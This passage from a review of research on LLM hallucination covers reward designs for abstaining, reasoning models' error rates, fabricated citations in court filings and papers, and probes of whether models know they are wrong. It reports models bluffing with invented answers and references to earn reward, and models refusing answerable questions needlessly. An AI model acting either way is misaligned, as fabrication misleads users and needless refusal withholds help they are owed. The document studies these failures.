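| Biographies | 15.7 / 27.7 | 18.1 / 19.2 | 83% / 69% | 34.7 / 47.4 |

FActScore rose on all three sets, but false claims per answer fell only on the biographies. On the other two, the model wrote much longer answers, so it made more false claims per answer even though a larger share of its claims were true. On HotpotQA it also answered far fewer questions. If the claim counts cover only the questions it answered, it made about 5.4 false claims per question asked after training, compared with 5.8 before. Wen, Lu and colleagues think the fall in questions answered is partly an artefact of the scoring software, which detects refusals by characteristic phrases, because the trained model often expressed uncertainty while still giving information.

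The choice of checker mattered too. When Vicuna 7B itself did the checking, FActScore on HotpotQA reached 69.7, the highest of any checker tested, but the answers contained only 4.2 true claims on average. A developer who chose a checker by FActScore alone would have ended up with the least informative model.

Later methods need less labelling or use labels more precisely. *Mask-DPO* (2025) trains only on the true sentences of the preferred answer and the false sentences of the rejected one, so it doesn't reinforce errors in the preferred answer. The version of DPO in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* needs only one true-or-false label per answer.

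Tian and colleagues report gains that support the weaker version of the verification-failure view, since a better judge removed errors that ordinary preference training leaves in. But many errors remained, and none of these methods was designed mainly to reward "I don't know" more than a false claim.

### Reasoning models trained on known answers

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer. Developers train them largely on questions with known answers, where a program can check the final result. OpenAI's system card for two such models, o3 and o4-mini, published in April 2025, reported that they hallucinated more than earlier models on PersonQA, the company's test of questions about people. If poor checking were the main problem, they should have hallucinated less.

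| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims overall, and therefore more true and more false ones. The figures allow a rough test of this explanation if both columns are shares of all the questions. In that case, o1 attempted 63% of the questions and o3 attempted 92%. Of the extra 29 answers per 100 questions, 12 were right and 17 were wrong. Answering more questions is therefore enough to explain o3's higher hallucination rate, without assuming that it has less knowledge than o1. The explanation does not work for o4-mini, which gave fewer right answers than o1 and three times as many wrong ones. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's result to its size, since smaller models have less knowledge of the world.

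Li and Ng (2025) argue in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, which also appeared as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, that rewarding only the final answer increases hallucination. The next table gives some of their results as the percentage of truthful or correct answers, so higher is better.

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
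| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |

The DeepSeek pair fits the claim, but the OpenAI pair contradicts it. The largest fall is in the third row, but that model learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's answers, not by reinforcement learning. Its result fits Goldberg's warning about copying a more knowledgeable model at least as well as a theory about rewards. The measurement may also be flawed. HaluEval asks which of two answers is correct, so guessing would be right about half the time. A score of 11.6% suggests that the test counted many unusable replies as errors.

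Li and Ng also give a mathematical argument. Suppose a model has probability $p$ of answering correctly and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The average size of the training signal is then proportional to $p$ and its variance to $p(1-p)$, so the noise exceeds the signal by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

At $p = 1\%$ the noise is about ten times the signal, and training is unstable. They add that the model must keep trying varied answers to find one that earns a reward, which makes false statements more likely. Finally, a model that always gives the same wrong answer earns zero every time and gets no signal to change. This last point explains why training might fail to remove a confident error, but not why it would create one.

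Their experiments offer better support. They trained Qwen2.5 7B with rewards for its final answer and for each sentence of its reasoning that agreed with supplied Wikipedia evidence. The share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 65.2% to 89.5%. On HaluEval, this model also did better than one trained on final answers alone. The two wrote answers of similar length, so length probably doesn't explain the gap. Checking the intermediate steps therefore seems to help, but the result does not show that final-answer rewards had made the model worse than it was before.

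*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) shows a change in willingness to abstain more clearly. On one set of questions, DeepSeek-R1 answered 83% of the answerable ones correctly, against 78% for DeepSeek-V3, but declined only 9% of the unanswerable ones, against 31%. DeepSeek built both on the same pretrained model, so the difference comes from later training. Reasoning training doesn't always have this effect. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half the questions, while o4-mini attempted nearly all of them.

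### Two rewards that differ only in the value of abstaining

Comparing finished models cannot isolate the effect of the reward. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a much cleaner test by training the same models with the same algorithm under two rewards. The two-valued reward gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The three-valued reward gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so guessing scores better than abstaining on average only when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right.

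Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares a model's answers to the same question with one another:

1. The model writes a group of answers to a question, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. An automatic judge compares each answer with the known one and assigns the reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
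4. The model becomes more likely to write answers with a positive advantage and less likely to write those with a negative one, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

In symbols, answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ has the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Two made-up groups of eight answers show how the rewards differ in practice.

| Group | Reward | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of abstaining | Advantage of a wrong answer |
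|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, 2 abstentions, 4 wrong | Two-valued | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 2 right, 2 abstentions, 4 wrong | Three-valued | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 2 abstentions, 6 wrong | Two-valued | – | 0 | 0 |
| 2 abstentions, 6 wrong | Three-valued | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |

Under the two-valued reward, training discourages abstention as strongly as a wrong answer when the group contains a right answer, and has no effect when the group contains none. Training can therefore only reduce abstention, which quickly fell to almost zero in Wei, Yang and colleagues' experiments.

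The next table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four sets of factual questions. The remaining answers were abstentions.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Right / wrong, from memory | Right / wrong, with retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 32.1% / 53.1% | 37.7% / 54.1% |
| RLHF | 20.7% / 57.8% | 42.9% / 49.6% |
| Two-valued reward | 36.7% / 63.3% | 52.2% / 47.7% |
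| Three-valued reward | 31.0% / 20.5% | 44.4% / 18.8% |

When the model answered from memory, the two-valued reward made it right more often but also raised its wrong answers from 53% to 63%. The three-valued reward cut wrong answers to 21%, with about one fewer right answer per 100 questions. A checker with the answer key scored the training answers in both cases, so the difference comes from the value each reward gives to abstaining. The guessing-incentive view predicts this difference, and the verification-failure view does not explain it.

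Better checking still made some difference. With retrieved documents, the two-valued reward lowered the share of wrong answers from 54% to 48%, a modest gain compared with the fall to 19% under the three-valued reward. The comparison with RLHF is less informative, because it covers one way of training one small model that Meta had already trained as an assistant.

### The abstention trap

As the last row of the table of advantages shows, when a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, abstaining gets the same large advantage however slightly its reward exceeds the reward for a wrong answer. This happens because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in size. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that such groups were common early in training and pushed models towards abstaining before they had learned to answer the questions they could. In one run with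 small batches, the model came to abstain on every question. All its responses then earned the same reward, so it stopped learning.

KARL, their alternative, bases the reward on the whole group of answers. If at least one is right, the algorithm treats the question as one the model can answer, and penalises abstentions as heavily as errors. If none is right, abstaining earns +1 and a wrong answer −1. In the first of two training stages, half the questions use this reward and half use a simple one given only for right answers, which encourages the model to try answering. In the second, every question uses the KARL reward, which turns the remaining persistent errors into abstentions.

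One right answer is weak evidence that a model knows the answer, as An and colleagues pointed out about earlier relabelling methods. A model that is right 10% of the time on a question has a 57% chance of at least one right answer in a group of eight. When that happens, KARL would penalise it for abstaining on a question it usually gets wrong.

Gao and colleagues tested two models on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. Each entry gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

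| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None, but told to abstain when unsure | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| Two-valued reward | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0 |
| Three-valued reward, as in TruthRL | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

The two-valued reward lowered Llama's error rate and raised Qwen's. Llama had rarely abstained before training, so it had few abstentions to turn into wrong answers, and it became better at answering correctly. Qwen had abstained on a third of the questions, and training replaced those abstentions with 14 more right answers and about 19 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Studies may disagree about whether final-answer rewards increase hallucination because the effect depends on how often the model abstained before training.

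KARL beat the three-valued reward with both models on the reliability score that Gao and colleagues use, but the ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses one point, KARL scores higher with Llama (26.0 to 23.4) but lower with Qwen (2.1 to 6.8). The three-valued reward also made Llama abstain more on reasoning puzzles, although Gao and colleagues had trained it only on factual questions. Its abstention rate on the puzzles rose from 2% to 28%, and its accuracy fell from 64% to 53%. With KARL, its accuracy was 63%.

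### How much to pay for "I don't know"

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining while keeping +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. They trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams and tested them on about 100 other questions. The second column, calculated from the rewards, shows how likely an answer must be to be right before guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining. The other columns show the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

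| Reward for abstaining | A guess pays above | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Each question had four options, so a blind guess is right 25% of the time. At a reward of −0.5 a model should never abstain, and neither model did. Granite collapsed at the bottom of the table because it answered only 47% of the questions correctly before training. A model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones does best to abstain on everything once the threshold exceeds its average accuracy, and Granite's abstentions jumped when the threshold rose from 37.5% to 50%. Qwen began at 68%, above every threshold in the table, and never collapsed. A reward that works for one model can therefore stop a less accurate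 one from answering, so developers have to consider the model's accuracy when they set it.

The opposite failure occurred with open-ended mathematics problems. Granite almost never answered them with "I don't know", so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward, and the trained model never abstained. Goldberg had predicted this problem in 2023 and suggested first teaching the phrase by imitation. Jha and colleagues did so by using "I don't know" as the answer to a random 30% of the training examples, and the model then abstained on 39% of the mathematics problems. Its wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, and its right answers from 46% to 35%. Gao and colleagues also found that the model's earlier behaviour mattered. When they used only the simple reward in KARL's first stage, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage never restored the behaviour.

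Another way to limit needless refusals is to penalise them directly. Liang, Zhai and Kang trained Abstain-R1, a model with 3 billion parameters, on answerable questions and questions with something missing, such as a problem that asks for $x^2 + y$ without defining $y$. Nobody could answer the incomplete questions, so they differ from questions the model merely lacks the knowledge to answer. On answerable questions, a right answer scored 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1. On unanswerable ones, abstaining scored 0.3, and correctly naming what was missing added 0.7.

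After training, the model declined 68% of the unanswerable questions, up from 9%, while needless refusals of answerable ones rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%. Without the penalty for needless refusals, that rate reached 36.2%. When the researchers left unanswerable questions out of the training data, the model rarely refused any question. It declined only 4.4% of the unanswerable ones but answered 67.5% of the answerable ones correctly, compared with 57.2% for the full method, so a developer who measured only accuracy would choose that version.

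In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead adjust the incentive to abstain for each question. If a share $\hat{p}$ of the model's attempted answers in a group are right, their method adds $1 - 2\hat{p}$ to the advantage of abstaining. This is +1 when every attempt fails, zero when half succeed and −1 when all succeed. They first tried adding the same amount to the reward, but this changed the group's average reward and weakened the signal from rare right answers to hard questions.

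TIAR was at best a slight improvement on TruthRL's reward. In a single training run, it had a better abstention score on 17 of 31 sets of questions, and a method with no real advantage would do at least that well by chance about a third of the time. The judge was an 8-billion-parameter language model that agreed with human annotators only about 82% of the time, so removing the human rater does not guarantee accurate checking.

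### Rates in current models

Pan and colleagues also tested leading commercial models from late 2025. One set of questions included some whose answers may have gone out of date, so a model should abstain on them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 73% of these questions, GPT-5.2 on 36% and Gemini 3 on 20%. Pan and colleagues' own version of Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 71%. The order was almost reversed for accuracy on the questions with known answers, where Gemini 3 scored 82%, GPT-5.2 70%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and the Llama model 52%. Knowing more does not seem to make a model more willing to abstain.

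By October 2026, some leading models combined wide knowledge with few errors. Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4% on AA-Omniscience v1.1. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, so the model answered at most 4% of all questions wrongly. OpenAI's PersonQA rates are not comparable, because they use different questions and a different denominator.

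Even Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model on the same test, failed to answer about a third of the questions correctly. Whether it abstained or guessed on those questions matters a great deal to users. Google and Anthropic have not published enough about their training to show whether these results came from a reward for abstaining, better checking or something else.

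## Fabricated citations and court filings

When someone asks a chat model for sources, it may cite an article that does not exist, with plausible authors, a journal and a year. Such references are hard to explain if models hallucinate because raters cannot check facts. Many facts take skill or time to check, but anyone with a search engine can find out in a minute or two whether an article exists. If hallucination persisted only where raters cannot check, invented references should have been among the first errors to disappear.

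The claim that raters reward what they cannot check can mean that they are unable to check, that checking each answer costs too much, or that nobody asked them to do it. Fabricated references that a quick search would expose are evidence against the first explanation. The other two remain possible, but they reveal much less about the limits of human judgment, because a developer could remove either obstacle by paying for more time or adding a line to the raters' guidelines.

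### How often models invent references

In 2023 Walters and Wilder had two OpenAI models write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then tried to find all 636 works the models cited. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. Many of the fakes paired a real author with a made-up title, so recognising the author's name would not have helped a reader spot them.

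Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to recent models and found that GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference. Their trend covers 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They class the 2023 finding as "expired", meaning the effect has shrunk to a fifth of its original size or less, so a typical rate of 11% would still count as expired. Some individual models still invent references often. The analysis is a blog post that has not been peer reviewed (UA.News, *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references*).

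Other measurements from 2026 found much higher rates. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that the share of invalid citations ranged from 14% (DeepSeek) to 95% (Hunyuan). *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), a preprint by a team at Columbia University, found that the models fabricated 55% of the medical references they supplied, the same share as GPT-3.5 three years earlier. These results can all be true because an average over many models includes weak ones, and because the topic matters. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reviews evidence that models invent more references on subjects their training data barely cover. The best models seem to have largely stopped inventing references on the topics that Walters and Wilder chose, while many others have not.

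*GhostCite* found no consistent benefit from switching on web search, even though search lets a model copy a reference it has found. Commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33% in a 2025 study by Magesh and others, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). That range covers hallucinations in general, not just invented cases.

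Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web links that ten models and agents with search from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave as sources. They counted a link as invented if it failed to load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had never saved a copy. By that measure, the systems invented between 3% and 13% of their links. A Google agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ran many searches and wrote reports with an average of 113 links, had the highest rate. For four OpenAI models, none of the failed links had an archived copy, which suggests that these models were composing addresses instead of copying them from search results.

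### Why models get published works wrong

References are also a puzzle for Kalai and colleagues' account of pretraining errors. Their singleton rate predicts errors on facts that appear once in the training data, but publications appear far more often. They are listed on personal pages, CVs, publishers' servers and conference announcements, and later articles cite them. By this logic, models should rarely get references wrong, as with the names of capital cities, but references have been a prominent source of hallucinations.

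Kalai and colleagues reply that the singleton rate sets only a minimum error rate, so a higher one doesn't contradict it. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database filled from the same text. As a rough illustration, suppose a title is 15 tokens long and the model gets each token right 98% of the time, independently of the others. It will reproduce the whole title only 74% of the time, and a title with one wrong word usually names a work that doesn't exist.

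Models seem to reproduce the well-known names in a field more accurately than the titles. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined references in scientific papers that matched no known work. When the author names in these references matched real researchers, those researchers had 69% more publications than the authors in a comparable sample of real references.

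The way people ask for references may also matter. The singleton rate in the theorem depends on how often the answer to a question appears in the training data, not how often the data mention a work. Fifty CVs and reference lists can repeat an article's title without stating what the article found. If someone asks for a study linking a certain drug to a certain side effect, the answer may appear in the data once or never, however often the title does. If so, references would not be an exception to the singleton rate, though nobody can tell without counting such questions in real training data.

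Whichever explanation is right, raters who looked up titles could have taught the model in later training to cite only works it knew well.

### What checking would cost

A worked example shows whether that would have been too expensive. Assume that a rater needs 3 minutes to read and score an answer, and another 1.5 minutes to look up each reference. With $n$ references per answer, the number of answers rated per hour is

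$$\frac{60}{3 + 1.5\,n}$$

The last three rows use the average number of links per answer that Rao and colleagues counted for three models from 2025.

| References per answer | Minutes per answer | Answers rated per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None, or none checked | 3 | 20 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 5.7 |
| 10.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 19 | 3.1 |
| 28.3 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 45 | 1.3 |
| 46.4 (GPT-5.1) | 73 | 0.8 |

Checking five references cuts a rater's output by more than two thirds, and checking everything in an answer with many sources takes over an hour. Developers who pay by the answer or set quotas give raters a strong reason to skip the checks.

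But the total time was manageable when the problem was at its worst. InstructGPT's raters ranked at least 132,000 answers. If every answer had contained five references, checking them all would have taken 16,500 hours, or about ten weeks of full-time work for a team of 40. The actual time would have been much shorter, since most prompts don't call for references.

Raters could also have checked a sample. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references, so a rater who spent three extra minutes per answer looking up two of them would have found at least one fake in 80% of answers, if the fakes were spread evenly. At 1.5 minutes per reference, finding each fake takes on average under 3 minutes at GPT-3.5's rate, about 8 minutes at GPT-4's, and two and a half hours at a rate of 1%. The argument that checking takes too long is therefore weak for the models of 2023 and grows stronger as models improve.

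But a program can easily do this part of the work. Rao and colleagues wrote a link checker in 83 lines of code and let three models use it while answering 435 questions.

| Model | Links per answer, without / with the checker | Links that led nowhere, without / with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 46.4 / 11.1 | 16.0% / 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.3 / 18.4 | 4.9% / 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.7 / 9.7 | 6.1% / 0.1% |

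The models improved with no new training and no human judgment, although GPT-5.1 and Claude also cited fewer links. The figures probably make the models look slightly better than they are. The checker could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, and another count in the same paper puts GPT-5.1's rate of likely invented links at 1.8%. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the checker but kept proposing links the checker had flagged.

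The checker confirms that a page exists, but someone has to read the page to tell whether it supports the claim beside it. This took Niwa and colleagues' professional annotators about three minutes per claim. The verification-failure view is more plausible when a model misdescribes a real source than when it invents one.

It is harder to establish whether anyone asked raters to look up references. InstructGPT's instructions told raters to put helpfulness first, so a rater comparing an answer that had ten well-formatted references with one that had three had a reason to choose the ten without looking any of them up. Outsiders cannot tell how common such instructions were for the leading commercial models.

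### Lawyers, litigants and judges

The best-known invented references appeared in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research and in 2023 filed a brief that cited at least six nonexistent court decisions, according to Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*. When the other side and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and said that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

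Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, began collecting these rulings in a database in April 2025. It covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, with a few exceptions where AI use was only alleged. It omits fakes that nobody noticed or that no court mentioned. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* (2025) reported 129 cases in 12 countries. Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) reports that Charlotin had found 1,455 by 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November.

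New cases have become less frequent. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He credits the decline largely to better models and tools, and he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. The decline is consistent with the lower rates that Queen and Zou measured in new models. But the counts depend on what judges write down and how quickly Charlotin finds it, so the latest figures may rise.

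Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict, which found that people representing themselves accounted for 60% of the American cases. Of 3,609 errors the company reviewed, 53% were invented cases, 26% misrepresented real ones and 20% were false quotations.

Fabricated citations have also appeared in the orders of judges, who have the means to check them. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes how an American appeals court took a case away from a federal judge in Mississippi in October 2026. The judge's law clerk had used a generative AI tool, and the order cited an appeal decision that didn't exist and attributed statements to fictitious people. The article also mentions a judge in Oklahoma who admitted using ChatGPT for research and drafting an order with two invented cases.

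These are failures by users and not direct evidence about raters, because a lawyer who files an invented case doesn't help train the next version of the model, as a rater who approves one does. The database also includes only people who didn't check and were caught, so it can't show how many users looked up their references and deleted the fakes. The cases do show that people may skip an easy check even when their own money and reputation depend on it. A rater with much less at stake probably needs an explicit instruction to check and enough time to do it.

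### Invented references in published papers

Researchers can come closer to measuring a rate of fabrication in scientific papers, because they can count the genuine references as well. Zhao and colleagues searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references fail to match because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases, so they used the failure rate before chatbots became common as a baseline and attributed the later excess to language models. By August 2025 the excess ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a server for biology preprints, to 1.91% on SSRN, which mostly hosts social science. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

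Most of the fabricated citations appeared in ones and twos among real references, so a few careless authors cannot account for them. This suggests that many authors took a list of real and fake references from a model and did not check all of it. The excess is far smaller than the fabrication rates of 20% to 91% found in laboratory tests of models between 2023 and 2025. Much of the difference must come from references that no model wrote, and some from authors who removed the fakes, but the data can't separate the two.

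The Columbia team's audits give much lower figures. The team found 1,135 apparent fabrications among 21.6 million references in 500,000 science and engineering papers, or about one in 19,000, according to Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026). Much of the gap is probably because they checked only references with a DOI, a registered identifier for a publication, which invented works often lack. Two experts confirmed 85.8% of a sample of the flagged references.

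Two teams found a steep rise in papers with fake citations. In science and engineering, the share with at least one went from 1 in 1,600 in 2023 to 1 in 435 in early 2026. In medical research, it went from 1 in 2,828 to 1 in 277, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* (2026). The newspaper also reports that Korean researchers withdrew their study of a generative AI agent because AI had made up 11 of the study's references.

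This rise came even as new models improved. Maxim Topaz, who led the Columbia audits, attributes it to wider use of language models, including older ones, according to UA.News. Papers also take months to be published, so those from early 2026 partly reflect the models of 2025.

Peer review is a closer comparison with raters than the court cases, because reviewers, like raters, judge other people's text. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. The reviewers and editors were experts who could have looked up any title, so an inability to check does not explain why the fakes got through. Checking every entry in a long reference list is slow, unrewarded work, and journals have not traditionally expected reviewers to do it.

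## Whether the model knows it is making things up

A reviewer who approves an invented reference could have searched for the title. The model that wrote it often can't search, but it may still have information that distinguishes titles it has seen from titles it is making up. If it doesn't, the invented reference is a capability failure, because the model lacks the fact and can't tell that it does. If it has that information and presents the title as real anyway, the invented reference is an alignment failure, because the model could have done what its user wanted and did something else.

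Raters who reward bluffing can teach a model to guess instead of saying it doesn't know, but they can't be the reason it never learned a fact.

### Definitions that an experiment can test

OpenAI tried to make this distinction measurable in its paper on Codex, a model that writes code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) calls a model misaligned if it is capable of outputting A and of telling whether the user wants A or B, but outputs B when the user would prefer A. A model counts as capable of a task if better prompting, fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used, or direct changes to the network can bring out a latent ability to do it. It also counts as capable if it succeeds at another task that requires the first.

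To apply the definition, the researchers placed three worked examples before each programming problem. Codex wrote worse code when the examples contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, and the gap was wider in larger models. Telling the model to write correct code helped only a little. The researchers thought it unlikely that the buggy examples had merely confused the model, because its training data contained many similar bugs.

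For hallucination, A is an admission of ignorance and B an invented answer. Any chat model can write "I don't know", so whether a model meets the definition depends on whether it can distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't. Meeting these conditions is sufficient but not necessary for a model to be misaligned, and failing to find the ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. The definition is also broad, because a model that would learn to admit ignorance with a little fine-tuning counts as misaligned beforehand, even if nothing in its training had yet linked the ability to admitting ignorance.

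The definition also depends on what users prefer. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranks responses from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer (OpenAI, 2025). One example uses MD5, a procedure that turns any text into a fixed-length string of characters. The string for "hello" appears all over the web, so the model should recite it. For "gremlin", the model should admit that it isn't sure and recommend a tool. Giving a wrong string introduced with "I believe" breaks the guideline, and giving it without the hedge is worse. Replying to a hard mathematics problem only by saying that it is too hard also breaks the guideline.

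Suppose, for illustration, that the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.7, 0, −0.5 and −2, and that an answer has probability $p$ of being right. Stating it flatly is better than hedging when

$$p - 2(1-p) > 0.7p - 0.5(1-p)$$

which requires $p$ above about 83%. Hedging is better than declining when $p$ is above about 42%. Between those two values, the model should answer and signal its doubt. Other numbers would move the thresholds, but a model can follow any version of the ranking only if it has at least a rough estimate of $p$.

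OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe the Spec as a document of intended behaviour and say that an August 2026 revision added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. A confident falsehood therefore falls short of what OpenAI intends, even if the model could not have avoided it.

### Confidence before and after post-training

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. For open questions, they had a model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that the answer was true. These estimates were informative, and they improved when the model first saw several of its own attempts. They also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would know it. These predictions partly carried over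 to new kinds of question but were less well calibrated there.

Later stages of training can distort this information. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, before and after post-training (all training that follows pretraining). The average gap between confidence and accuracy was under 1 percentage point before post-training and about 7 points after. The report does not separate the effect of training on human preferences from that of fine-tuning on example answers.

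A model can lose calibration without losing the information behind it. A language model turns a score $z_i$ for each option into a probability by

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where the temperature $T$ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the top score. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with RLHF was badly calibrated at first, but that raising $T$ to 2.5 largely corrected it. With two options, that change turns a confidence of 95% into about 76%. It never alters which option the model ranks higher. In that test, RLHF seems to have exaggerated the model's confidence and left much of its underlying judgment in place.

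These results concern probabilities that software can read but users don't see. A model has to learn to express them in its answers, for example by writing "I'm not sure", and OpenAI's 2024 models did this poorly when asked to state their confidence as a percentage.

### Signals inside the network

Researchers can train a probe on a model's internal states instead of relying on its words, as An and colleagues did. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues used probes to predict whether answers from small open models were right. The signal was strongest at the words that state the answer, such as the name of a city, so earlier studies that read only the end of the response had missed much of it. When the probe chose among 30 sampled answers to a question, it sometimes picked the right one even though the model usually gave a wrong one. However, a probe trained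 on one kind of task often did poorly on another, so these models don't appear to have a single general signal for truth.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a measure of how much a model knows beyond what it expresses. For a question with a set of correct answers $A$ and a set of wrong ones $W$, knowledge is the share of pairs in which a scoring method $S$ ranks the correct answer higher:

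$$K = \frac{1}{|A||W|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{w\in W}\mathbf{1}[S(a) > S(w)]$$

With 4 correct and 6 wrong answers, there are 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, and a method that ranks the correct answer higher in 18 of them scores 0.75. In all three models tested, scoring answers with a probe showed more knowledge than scoring them by the model's observable outputs. The average relative gap was 40%, though it varied widely between models. For some questions the probe ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, yet the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

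These results need careful reading. Researchers train probes on labelled examples, so a probe may learn that models tend to get questions about rare names wrong. That is useful, but it differs from the model assessing its own answer. A model that ranks the right answer first but never writes it has failed to retrieve it, which is as much a problem of capability as of honesty.

The 2026 experiments by An and colleagues show how early such a signal appears. They trained one probe on the model's state at the end of the question, before it began to answer, and another on its state after the answer. They used each probe to choose the examples for teaching Llama 3 8B when to abstain, then scored the trained models out of 100 on a measure that combines answering known questions with declining unknown ones.

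| Questions | Probe read the question only | Probe read the question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, the kind used to train the probes | 77.1 | 76.7 |
| Questions typed into a search engine | 64.0 | 63.3 |
| School science exams | 68.3 | 69.3 |
| SimpleQA | 30.7 | 31.2 |

Reading the answer added almost nothing. A model therefore has much of the information it needs to decline before it starts making things up. But the two groups of questions overlapped in what An and colleagues call a gray zone, where the model's internal state did not reliably show whether it would be right. This limit was clear on SimpleQA, where the question-only version scored 94.8 for abstaining on questions the model didn't know and only 18.4 for answering those it did. It had learned that it couldn't answer most of these obscure questions, but it could not pick out the few it could have answered.

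### Familiar names that mislead

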